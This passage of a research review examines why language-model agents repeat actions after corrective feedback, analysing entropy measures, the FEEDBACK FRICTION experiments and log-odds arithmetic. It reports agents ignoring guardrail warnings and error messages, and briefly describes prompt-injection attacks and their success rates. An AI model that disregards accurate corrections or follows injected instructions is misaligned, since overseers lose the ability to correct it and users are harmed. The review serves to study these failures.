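# Why confident language-model agents resist corrective feedback: low output entropy and the persistence of original actions

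## What are output entropy and corrective feedback in an agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that reasons about a task, acts, and reads the result in a repeating loop. It usually acts by calling a tool, such as a file editor or a search function. Some agents repeat an action after clear and accurate feedback that it is wrong. This failure, called feedback resistance, wastes steps and can let a harmful action through. One proposed explanation is that the model was too certain, having put nearly all its probability on one action, and the feedback shifted too little of that probability to other actions.

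*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) describes an agent that kept repeating a failed call. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. It converted 88 kilometres to miles, then tried to save the answer with the call `write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`, and the tool returned an error. At each of the four remaining steps, the agent repeated the exact call and got an error. The run reached its limit of six steps with the task unsolved. This is an extreme case, because Gumaan chose the task with the most exact repeats. Over all 24 tasks, 31% of the agent's failed actions were exact copies of a call that had already failed in the same run.

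### The agent loop

Between the model and its tools sits the harness, the program that runs the model's actions and decides what text the model sees next. At each step the harness assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions with descriptions of the tools, the user's goal, and a transcript of the steps so far. The model writes an action. The harness runs it, collects the result (the observation) and adds both to the transcript. In Gumaan's notation,

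C_{t+1} = C_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t),

where C_t is the context at step t, a_t the action, o_t the observation, and ⊕ means "append". Most harnesses take this pattern from ReAct, a design that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, and they append the action word for word even when it failed. By the sixth step of the file-writing run, the context held four copies of the faulty call, each with an error message after it.

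The model's weights do not change during such a run, so feedback can alter the next action only by changing the text in the context, and thereby the probabilities of what the model writes next.

A guardrail interrupts the agent's loop to check a proposed action before it runs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, divide each step into a plan in words and an action consisting of a tool and its arguments, and their guardrail checks both. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a blocked action never runs. The agent receives the objection and proposes another action from the same state. An error message, by contrast, arrives after the agent has tried the call, and a call that fails halfway may already have changed something.

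### From probabilities to entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole action is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The output distribution is the set of probabilities for all possible tokens, actions or answers in a given context.

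Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p log p,

with the sum running over all the options. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when K options are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A related quantity is the log-odds, the logarithm of one option's probability divided by its rival's. For an agent with only two possible actions, the numbers look like this:

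| Probability of the first action | Entropy (nats) | Log-odds, first against second | Average number of draws until the second action appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.85 | about 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 4.60 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

The last two rows differ by only 0.05 nats of entropy, but their odds differ by a factor of ten. Near certainty, entropy levels off while the log-odds keep growing. For the second action in the bottom row to become as likely as the first, feedback would have to lower the log-odds by 6.91, which means cutting the odds to about a thousandth. How far feedback actually moves the odds has to be measured.

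Developers can also sharpen or flatten the distribution by changing the temperature T, which divides the scores z before softmax, so the probabilities become softmax(z/T). With two actions, this divides the log-odds by T. If an action has probability 0.99 at T = 1, raising T to 2 lowers that probability to about 0.91 and raises the entropy from 0.056 to 0.31 nats. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.9999.

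Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. If a single token determines the action, a greedy agent that gives its first action a probability of 0.70 behaves exactly like one that gives it 0.999. *ARES* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, notes that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token chosen from it. Gumaan's agent used greedy decoding, so its five identical calls do not show how certain the model was.

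### Entropy over tokens, actions, sequences and meanings

"The agent's entropy" can mean several things, depending on the options over which the sum runs.

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, usually averaged over all positions in an output. It takes little compute, since one output is enough if the next-token probabilities are available (*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, 2026). Some vendors, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, release token probabilities through their APIs, but entropy computed from them is probably slightly too low, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025).

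Action entropy measures how widely an agent's probability is spread over the actions it could take at one step. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) computed it for an agent in a simulated retail help desk, which could call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer. They took the probability that the model would start a tool call, divided it among the tools according to the probabilities of their names, and assigned the remainder to replying. They preferred this to token entropy because free-form reasoning text raises token entropy, while fixed formatting and arguments copied from the context lower it. At 53 decision points with undisturbed tool results, the median action entropy was about 0.005 nats, against a possible maximum of 2.83, and 31 of the 53 values were below 0.01. Entropy this low may be normal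 for tool-using agents, though the figures come from one model (Qwen3-8B) in one domain. The measure also treats two calls to the same tool with different arguments as the same action, so it can't distinguish a `write_file` call repaired after feedback from a repeat of the broken one.

When there are too many possible actions to score, or the model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers sample several actions from the same context and estimate entropy from how often each one appears. *ENVS* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, drew eight samples per state at temperature 1 and grouped them by type of action and rough screen position. If one action has probability 0.99, all eight samples will agree about 92% of the time and the estimated entropy will be zero, so eight samples are hardly enough to distinguish a probability of 0.99 from 0.999.

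Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, uses "action entropy" differently, to mean the variety of actions in logged runs. Measuring this requires no access to the model, but the value can be high even when the agent is certain at a single step. In one of Arigbabu's tests, an agent took the same five distinct steps in every run. Its action entropy was 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions, while the entropy over whole runs was zero. Arigbabu cautions that a low value may reflect focus or rigidity.

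Sequence entropy measures uncertainty over the complete output. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, distinguish it from the average token entropy that training software usually reports. The gap between the two grows with output length. A 200-token output with an average token entropy of 0.05 nats has a sequence entropy of about 10 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 22,000 equally likely texts. There are too many possible texts to list, so researchers usually estimate sequence entropy by sampling several outputs and averaging their negative log-probabilities. *LProp* (2026), a study of uncertainty in agents, used ten sampled runs for this.

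Many of those texts will mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy removes that variation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers (ten in most of their tests), group two answers together if each implies the other, and compute the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. The entropy over wordings is 1.09 nats, nearly the maximum for three options, but the entropy over meanings is zero because all ten answers belong to one group.

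Average token entropy can also be low when semantic entropy is high. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named G12D. If such an answer has twenty tokens, and nineteen are certain while one is an even choice between C and D, the average token entropy is only 0.035 nats, but the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two meanings. An agent's tool call can similarly be a long, predictable string in which one uncertain token decides which file the agent deletes.

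| Measure | Spread over | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | next tokens, averaged over positions | token probabilities; one output is enough |
| Action entropy at a step | possible actions | action probabilities, or repeated sampling from one context |
| Sequence entropy | complete outputs | token probabilities and, in practice, repeated sampling |
| Semantic entropy | meanings of answers | repeated sampling and a test for equal meaning; probabilities are optional |

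None of these measures shows whether the agent is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 99 in 100 of the actions to which it assigns a probability of 0.99 are correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found agents systematically overconfident, but it asked them to judge their own success, and their judgements may not match the probabilities behind their actions.

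### Kinds of corrective feedback

Corrective feedback is any signal from outside the model that its answer or action is wrong. It may be a bare "wrong", a critique with reasons, an error message from a tool, a guardrail warning or a correction from the user. These signals differ in how much they help with the next attempt and how much an agent should trust them.

A bare verdict rules out one action and leaves the agent to find another, while fuller feedback also helps it choose. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to publish a summary report but is about to publish a draft containing personal identifiers. Full feedback identifies the forbidden disclosure and recommends removing the identifiers first. A stripped version omits the explanation, the policy, the suggested action and the risk score. Error messages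 also vary in detail. Gumaan's harness could return anything from the error category alone to a message with the tool's correct signature and a hint about the repair. Sun and colleagues trained their guardrail to answer "proceed", "update" or "refuse", with reasons, so that an agent can drop the harmful part of a plan and keep the legitimate task.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a guardrail's explanation adds to its safety rating when an agent faces prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in text the agent reads. The attacks succeeded 86.5% of the time without a guardrail, 26% when the guardrail passed on only its rating, and 7% when it gave the full explanation. The agent succeeded at its proper task about 52% of the time both without a guardrail and with the rating alone, and 58% with the explanation. So most of the safety gain came with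 the rating alone, and the explanation helped the agent choose a better action.

A tool's error message is the most trustworthy evidence that a call failed, because it comes from trying the call. But a failed call is not always a mistake. A lookup may fail for a temporary reason, in which case it makes sense to try again. When Xu and colleagues replaced an order record with an error message, the agent's preferred action often became reading the same order again, which is a reasonable repetition.

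Guardrails and critics can miss real problems or flag ones that don't exist. The existing guardrails that Sun and colleagues tested caught only 59% of prompt-injection attacks on average. Fewer than 38% of the attacks they caught were blocked, so an accurate warning did not reliably change what the agent did.

Users know best what they want, but they are much less reliable judges of whether a calculation is right. Their feedback may also be unclear. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that "this is wrong" is itself imprecise language that the agent has to interpret. An agent that misunderstands the remark might change the wrong part of its answer and so appear to resist the correction.

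A good response to corrective feedback involves both dropping the flagged action and getting back to the goal. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that agents often fail to get back to their goal after a safety check blocks a step. Agents can also fail in the opposite way to feedback resistance, by giving up a correct action because someone criticised it. An agent that gave way to every objection would never show feedback resistance, but it would still be a poor agent.

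### The claim in three parts

Mou and colleagues found that without a guardrail, their agent's token entropy fell steadily during a run. They interpreted this as growing overconfidence in potentially harmful actions, which is close to the idea that low entropy makes agents resist correction. That idea contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The persistence claim is that agents repeat actions that feedback has flagged. Testing it requires counting how often an agent repeats an action after accurate feedback, separately from sensible retries and cases where the feedback was wrong.

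The prediction claim is that low entropy predicts when an agent will persist with its original action despite corrective feedback. To test this, researchers have to measure entropy before the feedback arrives and compare the agent's later behaviour across low-entropy and high-entropy choices. They also have to specify what the entropy is measured over, since it can be low for the choice of tool but high for the tool's argument, or low for the meaning of an output but high for its wording.

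The stronger, causal claim is that agents keep flagged actions because their distributions are concentrated. A correlation cannot establish this. The text of the failed call, which is still in the context, might both make a repeat more likely and narrow the distribution. The agent might have read the feedback and given it little weight. Or training might have made a model both certain and hard to correct, without either trait causing the other. A proper test would change the concentration while keeping the context and feedback fixed, then check whether the agent abandons more of its wrong actions without also abandoning more of its right ones.

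## Does a model's confidence predict whether it accepts a correction?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested whether confident models are harder to correct. They gave models feedback from another model that had access to the correct answer, let them try again for up to ten rounds, and compared the results with two measures of confidence. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded from token probabilities that overconfidence did not explain why models failed to correct their answers. They

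 reached a different conclusion in the version published at NeurIPS, where they used semantic entropy and found that models resist correction when they are confident. This result supports the claim that confidence predicts whether a model accepts a correction, but problems with the entropy measure weaken the evidence.

The models in this experiment answered questions and did not call tools, so the results carry over to agents only by analogy.

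### How the experiment worked

A model called the solver answered a question. If the answer was wrong, a feedback model commented on it, and the solver tried again with all its earlier answers and the comments on them in its context. The exchange ended when the solver answered correctly or after ten rounds.

Each solver stopped at its first correct answer, so it never had a correct answer challenged. Accuracy therefore couldn't fall from round to round, and the experiment can't show how often similar comments would have led a solver to abandon a correct answer. Even a solver that changed its answer after every comment might have scored well.

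The five solvers were Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. These models came out between December 2024 and April 2025, so the scores below describe that generation, not the much stronger models of late 2026. Claude with extended thinking ran at temperature 1. The others ran at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, so their repeated answers do not show how certain they were.

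The solvers faced nine tasks, all with definite right answers:

- competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500)
- trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA)
- multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro)
- graduate-level science questions (GPQA)
- multiplication of five-digit numbers, once in ordinary arithmetic and once in base 16

Jiang and colleagues compared three grades of feedback. The lowest was a bare statement that the answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the solver received the correct answer and wrote a comment on its own mistake. For the highest grade, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer and all previous attempts, then wrote the comment.

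The comments were supposed to guide the solver without giving the answer away. The feedback model had instructions not to reveal the answer, and a filter replaced any correct answer that still appeared with "[masked]". For multiple-choice questions, the filter removed the letter of the correct option. For ordinary multiplication, it also removed the intermediate products, because a solver that had those would only need to add them up.

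The feedback model received worked solutions for AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and the two multiplication tasks. For the other four tasks, it received only the final answer and had to infer the solver's mistake.

### How much the solvers corrected

Feedback helped a great deal, mostly in the first two to four rounds, and detailed feedback helped more than telling the model only that its answer was wrong. With the best feedback, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with the minimal feedback. Llama-4-Scout gained 33.3 and 13.1 points in the same comparison. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so Maverick's 26.7-point gain amounts to eight problems.

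*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) reports a similar difference on another task, translating English requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. All four models tested scored higher, by 9.6 to 26.5 points, with comments that identified the mistake than with a generic instruction to try again. The differences were largest for two small Qwen2.5 models. Each model could retry under both conditions, so the higher scores came from the content of the feedback.

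Jiang and colleagues then estimated a target accuracy for each task, the score an ideal solver would reach by making full use of the feedback it received. Faulty feedback lowers this target. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. On base-16 multiplication, no solver exceeded 20%, though both Claude models were nearly perfect on ordinary multiplication.

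To find out why errors remained, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that the two Claude solvers never got right. Two people checked a random sample of 50 errors from each task, and their labels agreed with o4-mini's 96% of the time.

| Task | Claude 3.7: feedback resistance | Claude 3.7: faulty feedback | With extended thinking: feedback resistance | With extended thinking: faulty feedback |
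|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 25.0% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 28.0% | 62.8% | 30.8% |

Faulty feedback was much more common on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, where the feedback model had no worked solution. On one multiple-choice law question, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly pointed the solver to the wrong legal theory. A solver would have been right to ignore those comments.

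Jiang and colleagues counted an error as feedback resistance when the solver failed to use the feedback accurately over several rounds, so these percentages don't measure how often solvers repeated an answer. A solver that followed the advice and then made a new arithmetic mistake would also count, even though it had changed its answer. On base-16 multiplication, a solver may accept every comment and still be unable to do the calculation.

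The multiple-choice tasks offer better evidence of repetition. Solvers often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already rejected, although Jiang and colleagues had worried that they would succeed by elimination, trying A, then B, then C. Even without understanding the comments in the feedback, a solver that never repeated a rejected letter would need at most four attempts on GPQA, which has four options, and ten on MMLU Pro, which has up to ten.

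When asked, the solvers said they understood the feedback in over 95% of cases and that they would update their beliefs in over 96%. Because they nearly always said yes, their answers can't be used to tell which solvers went on to correct themselves.

In one example, Llama-4-Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The region closer to the centre is bounded by slanting lines halfway between the centre and each corner. Each line cuts its quarter of the rectangle into two equal parts, so the answer is 1/2. Scout assumed the region was a smaller rectangle with sides half as long and answered 1/4. After the feedback explained the slanting boundary, Scout replied that its understanding had changed and described the lines correctly, but then treated the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

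### Two measures of confidence

The earlier analysis measured how probable the solver's first answer was, token by token:

confidence = exp[(1/T) Σ log p(a_t | a_<t, q)].

Here q is the question, a_t is the token at position t of the answer, a_<t is the text before it, and T is the number of tokens. The formula gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It does not include feedback, so it measures the solver's confidence before any correction.

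Jiang and colleagues applied this measure to Llama-4-Scout on four tasks. The model's confidence was a good guide to whether its first answer was right, but not to how much its accuracy would improve. On GPQA, the largest gains came at moderate confidence. On MMLU and MMLU Pro, the gains were fairly flat, with somewhat more improvement on less confident questions, which may only be because accuracy on those questions started low. On TriviaQA, the gains rose and fell without a pattern. The abstract of the paper's earlier version listed overconfidence among the causes the team had ruled out.

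The published version keeps this analysis in an appendix and adds the one based on semantic entropy. For each question, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers at temperature 0.7 and grouped them by final answer, so that two different derivations of the same number counted as one meaning. They sorted the questions into buckets by entropy, each 0.2 wide, and calculated an improvement rate for each bucket:

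improvement rate = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy).

Solvers retried only their wrong answers, so this rate is the share of initially wrong answers that they eventually corrected. It was near zero in the low-entropy buckets and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 at higher entropy. Llama-3.3 and Llama-4-Scout showed broadly the same pattern across GPQA, MATH-500, MMLU Pro, TriviaQA and ordinary multiplication. Jiang and colleagues state in the published abstract that semantic entropy "predicts feedback resistance". They did not run this analysis on Claude.

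### Why the measures could disagree

Averaging over tokens can hide the one uncertain token that decides an answer, as in the sotorasib example. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and every token except the deciding one has a probability of 0.99. The confidence score is 0.990 if the deciding token also has a probability of 0.99, and 0.987 if its probability is 0.5, an even split between two answers. Semantic entropy would easily distinguish the two cases.

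Conversely, varied wording lowers the token score even when the solver always reaches the same result. Jiang and colleagues' token scores also fell within a narrow range, from 0.91 to 0.99 on GPQA, which left little variation to base a prediction on.

The analyses also measured improvement differently. The token analysis subtracted initial accuracy from final accuracy, and the result depends on how many errors there are to fix. If 90 of 100 confident answers are initially right and feedback corrects half of the rest, accuracy rises by 5 points. If 40 of 100 unconfident answers are initially right and feedback corrects half of the rest, it rises by 30. The solver accepts correction equally often in both groups, but the confident group appears more resistant. This flaw should have exaggerated any link between confidence and resistance, so it does not explain why the token analysis found such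 a weak link.

The two scores may also differ in timing. The token score measures the solver's confidence before any feedback. If the entropy score measures it afterwards, the two analyses are about confidence at different points, and their results need not conflict.

### Did the entropy measure include the feedback?

Jiang and colleagues describe the input to their entropy measure as "question, previous answer, and feedback", and say they sampled each answer "given the feedback". Taken literally, this means they measured the solver's certainty after it had seen the correction.

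If entropy is measured after the solver reads the feedback, the result is partly circular. For example, a solver might answer B, read an accurate comment on its mistake, and then give B in 49 of 50 samples. Its entropy is low and it will probably fail to improve, but both are true because it has already ignored the comment. Entropy measured at this point could still be an early sign that further rounds will fail, but it would not show that solvers that were certain before the feedback are harder to correct.

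The circularity is only partial, because entropy would also be low if all 50 samples had switched to the right answer. Such cases would have raised the improvement rate in the low-entropy buckets, but that rate was near zero, so the samples there must have agreed mostly on wrong answers. The published curves do not show whether they agreed on the answer that the feedback had just rejected, which would be persistence, or on a new wrong one, which would not.

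The previous answer could also lower the entropy just by being in the context. Gumaan found that small models became more likely to write a failed call once the transcript contained it. Feedback can change confidence as well. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a memory experiment in which models rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Corrective feedback reduced the odds of a higher rating by about 14%, and the reduction did not depend on whether the models were right. A stated rating is not the same as entropy, but this result is a reason not to use confidence measured after feedback as a substitute for confidence before it.

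Other parts of the paper suggest that the entropy may have come from the question alone. A caption refers to it as "initial confidence". The curves also show the initial accuracy in each entropy bucket, so the buckets include questions the solver got right the first time. Those questions received no feedback under the experiment's rules. Jiang and colleagues must therefore have measured at least some entropies without feedback, or written feedback on correct answers just for this analysis. They don't explain which.

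It is unclear whether entropy was measured before or after the feedback, and this matters a good deal for the claim that entropy predicts how a model responds. If it was measured before, entropy did predict the responses of two models. If it was measured afterwards, much of the result may just describe solvers that had already failed to respond. Repeating the measurement on the question alone, with the same solvers and the same improvement rate, would settle whether entropy predicts the response.

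The entropy formula also weights each sampled answer by its probability, although likelier answers already turn up more often in the sample. This can distort the estimate because long solutions can differ widely in probability, as small differences at each token add up. If one of 50 sampled solutions is five nats more probable than each of the others, the formula as written gives it about 148 times the weight of any other. Even if the other 49 agree on a different answer, that answer gets only about a quarter of the probability. Estimated entropy could then be low even when the samples disagree, or the apparent favourite could be an answer that the solver rarely gives.

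The buckets are also coarse near certainty. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.2 corresponds to a two-way choice with probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The lowest bucket covers everything from there to complete certainty, so it cannot show whether an answer with probability 0.999 is harder to change than one with probability 0.95.

### Which errors remain when a solver is confident

Even if the entropy was measured before the feedback, confident and unconfident solvers would make different kinds of error. The token analysis showed that confident answers are usually right, so the low-entropy buckets may contain few errors, and those may be unusually hard to fix.

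For another appendix, Jiang and colleagues had Llama-3.3 answer each question 100 times and sorted the questions by how often it was right. The table compares the questions it got right most often with those it got right least often, using counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Task | Errors on questions it got right less than 10% of the time | Of these, corrected | Errors on questions it got right more than 90% of the time | Of these, corrected |
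|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56 | 45 (80%) | 1 | 1 |
| TriviaQA | 117 | 87 (74%) | 6 | 4 |
| MMLU Pro | 235 | 157 (67%) | 13 | 13 |
| Five-digit multiplication | 342 | 245 (72%) | 11 | 7 |

On TriviaQA, Llama-3.3 answered 650 questions correctly more than 90% of the time, which left only six errors for feedback to correct. A low-entropy bucket could similarly contain hundreds of questions and very few errors. Jiang and colleagues mark buckets with fewer than ten questions as unreliable, but the improvement rate is measured only on the errors. If a bucket has three errors and feedback corrects none, the measured rate is zero, but a true rate as high as 63% would be consistent with the data at the usual 95% level.

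The table also shows that feedback fixed between two-thirds and four-fifths of Llama-3.3's errors on questions it almost never got right on its own. The model probably gave the same wrong answer nearly every time to some of these questions and many different wrong answers to others, but the appendix does not distinguish them. If feedback almost never corrects a consistently repeated wrong answer, such answers can make up at most about a fifth of this group on GPQA and a third on MMLU Pro. There may still be confident errors that feedback never corrects, but they would be a minority of the errors here.

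Some of the errors that models refuse to correct may not be errors. One of the paper's examples of feedback resistance is an MMLU question that asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. Llama-4-Scout chose wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. Wheat did not match the answer key, and the feedback contained a hint toward another cereal but no evidence. Scout kept its answer with good reason, because histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico. When a model is confident and usually right, a larger share of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the answer key, and no feedback should persuade it to change those answers.

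However, faulty answer keys probably don't explain most of the remaining failures. A wrong key would tend to make every solver fail the same question, but the three Llama models mostly failed different ones. Of the questions that at least one of them failed, all three failed only 2 of 29 on GPQA and 30 of 163 on MMLU Pro. Wrong keys could still matter in the low-entropy buckets, where a few questions can determine the improvement rate.

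Jiang and colleagues looked for other causes of resistance to feedback and found no clear ones. Llama-3.3 was no more resistant on trivia about subjects with more Wikipedia page views, a measure of how well known they are. Harder problems did not consistently produce more resistance either. Scout's initial accuracy was 2.2% on five-digit multiplication and 0.9% on six-digit multiplication, but it improved more on the six-digit problems.

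### What changing the sampling achieved

If a solver keeps its old answer because its output distribution is concentrated, sampling more widely should help it correct itself. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways to widen sampling with Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick.

They first raised the temperature from zero in steps of 0.15 with each attempt. This made the answers more varied but barely improved accuracy. Most of the new answers were also wrong, since an open-ended question has far more wrong answers than right ones.

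They then combined the rising temperature with a ban on repeats. At each attempt, the solver generated 25 answers. The program removed those whose final answer the solver had already given and picked one of the rest at random. If all 25 were repeats, it picked one of those. Accuracy rose clearly on both multiple-choice and open-ended tasks, so repetition was part of the problem, but accuracy still fell short of the target on every task.

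Each GPQA question has only three wrong options, so a solver that was still wrong after ten attempts must have repeated wrong answers at least seven times, unless badly formatted answers used up some attempts. The program allowed a repeat only when all 25 samples for that attempt were repeats, so the right option failed to appear in at least 175 samples. With a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, it would be absent from all 175 only about once in 8,000 times. In these cases the solver therefore gave almost no probability to the right answer, even after repeated feedback and at a higher temperature.

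This is stronger evidence than the entropy curves that feedback failed to change the solver's distribution, although it describes the solver after several rounds, not before the first. It also shows that low entropy is not the only obstacle to correction. A solver that split its probability equally among the three wrong options would have an entropy of 1.10 nats, close to the four-option maximum of 1.39, and would still never choose the right one.

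## Why would a concentrated distribution be hard to move, and does randomness help?

If corrective feedback lowers the log-odds of an action by a fixed amount, it will overturn a weak preference but not a strong one. This is the main argument for expecting low-entropy agents to resist correction. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that feedback has about the same effect at every level of confidence, which is not reliably true of language models. Raising the temperature makes agents repeat themselves somewhat less, but it does little to help them choose the right action.

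### The log-odds argument

Suppose an agent chooses between its original action, A, and one alternative, B. Let p be the probability of A before the feedback and L = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. If the feedback lowers the log-odds by s nats, the new probability p′ satisfies

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = L − s, so p′ = 1/(1 + e^−(L − s)).

A shift of 3 nats divides the odds by e³, or about 20:

| Probability of A before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability of A after | Greedy choice after |
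|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | −2.15 | 0.10 | B |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.60 | 0.83 | A |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.91 | 0.98 | A |

A greedy agent switches only if s is larger than L. Here the feedback makes the top-row agent switch every time and has no visible effect on the other two.

An agent that samples its actions will eventually try B, after about 6 draws on average if A has a probability of 0.83 and about 51 if it has 0.98. Repeated feedback could also add up. If each warning lowered the log-odds of A over B by another 3 nats, a greedy agent that initially gave A a probability of 0.99 would switch after two warnings, and one that gave it 0.999 would need three.

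The same shift in log-odds lowers the probability of A by 60 percentage points in the top row but by only 2 in the bottom row. Someone comparing probabilities might conclude that the most confident agent had nearly ignored the feedback, although its log-odds moved as far as the others'. Experiments on whether confident agents give feedback less weight should therefore compare log-odds.

### When persistence is reasonable

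Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift that a piece of feedback deserves. In terms of odds, it says

P(right | flag) / P(wrong | flag) = P(right) / P(wrong) × P(flag | right) / P(flag | wrong).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a flag justifies a shift of s = log[P(flag | wrong) / P(flag | right)]. If a critic flags 95% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones, the justified shift is log 19, or 2.94 nats, close to the 3 nats in the table.

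Suppose a well-calibrated agent takes 10,000 actions, giving each a 0.99 probability of being right, and a critic checks them all. The critic flags 495 of the 9,900 right actions and 95 of the 100 wrong ones. About 84% of its flags are false alarms, so without further information the agent should keep a flagged action.

If the agent is overconfident and only 70% of those actions are right, the critic flags 350 right actions and 2,850 wrong ones, so 89% of its flags are correct. If the agent still behaves as though each action were 99% likely to be right, it will keep most of the flagged actions, and nearly nine in ten of those it keeps will be wrong.

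Even well-founded confidence does not justify ignoring strong evidence. If an error message is 100,000 times as likely after a wrong call as after a right one, seeing it should lower the log-odds that the call is right by 11.5 nats, which takes the probability from 0.999 to 0.01. So persistence is a mistake when the agent's confidence is unearned or when the agent gives the feedback too little weight.

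This is harder to apply to agents, because the probability of choosing an action differs from the probability that the action is right. If A has a 70% chance of being right and B has 30%, an agent with one attempt should choose A every time. Its action entropy would then be zero, but 3 nats of evidence for B should still make it switch. The very low action entropies that Xu and colleagues measured at tool calls may therefore come from agents that consistently choose one action without being sure it is right.

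### Does feedback shift the odds by a fixed amount?

The equation for p′ holds for any feedback, since s stands for the change in the log-odds. It becomes an argument about resistance only if we also assume that s is about as large for confident agents as for unconfident ones.

A language model's concentrated distribution is not necessarily hard to move, because the model computes a new distribution from the whole context rather than adjusting the old one. An agent might assign a probability of 0.999 to deleting a file and then, after a guardrail recommends archiving it, assign 0.999 to archiving. Low initial entropy would not prevent this shift of 13.8 nats.

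A short piece of text can almost completely determine a model's action. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) had two models choose among six action codes. They chose the required code 3% of the time when given only background information about the situation, and every time when given only the field that determined the action. When the field came from a different situation, GPT-5.4 mini still followed it in 96% of cases and Qwen3-Max in 53%. The field contained the action code, so it was closer to an instruction than to a criticism, and Jia did not report the log-odds of individual choices. But the models clearly had no general inability to change course.

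#### Evidence that log-odds add up

The fixed-shift assumption does have some support. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B takes on a persona that it normally avoids, such as a psychopathic or nihilistic one. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 example exchanges with answers that fitted the persona. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push its outputs in a chosen direction. They described the results with one equation:

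log-odds of the persona's answer = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m.

Here b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constants γ, α and a come from fitting the equation to the model's answers. Because of the exponent 1 − α, each additional example has less effect than the one before.

This equation predicts an S-shaped curve, in which the early examples barely change the probability of the persona's answer and then a few more change it abruptly. Across five personas, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out of the fit. The equation also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. The model needed more examples when steered away from the persona and fewer when steered towards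 it.

These results fit the log-odds argument well, and because each additional example has less effect, confident models are even harder to move. Without steering, the number of examples needed to reach even odds is (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, this number would grow with the square of the starting log-odds. A model that started at a probability of 0.99 against the persona would then need about 29 times as many examples as one that started at 0.70, although its log-odds are only 5.4 times as large.

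However, Bigelow and colleagues gave the model examples of a pattern to imitate and never told it that an answer was wrong. They also fitted the equation to averages over many questions, with one starting value for each persona. They did not test whether the individual answers the model was surest of were the hardest to change.

#### The same answer with different resistance

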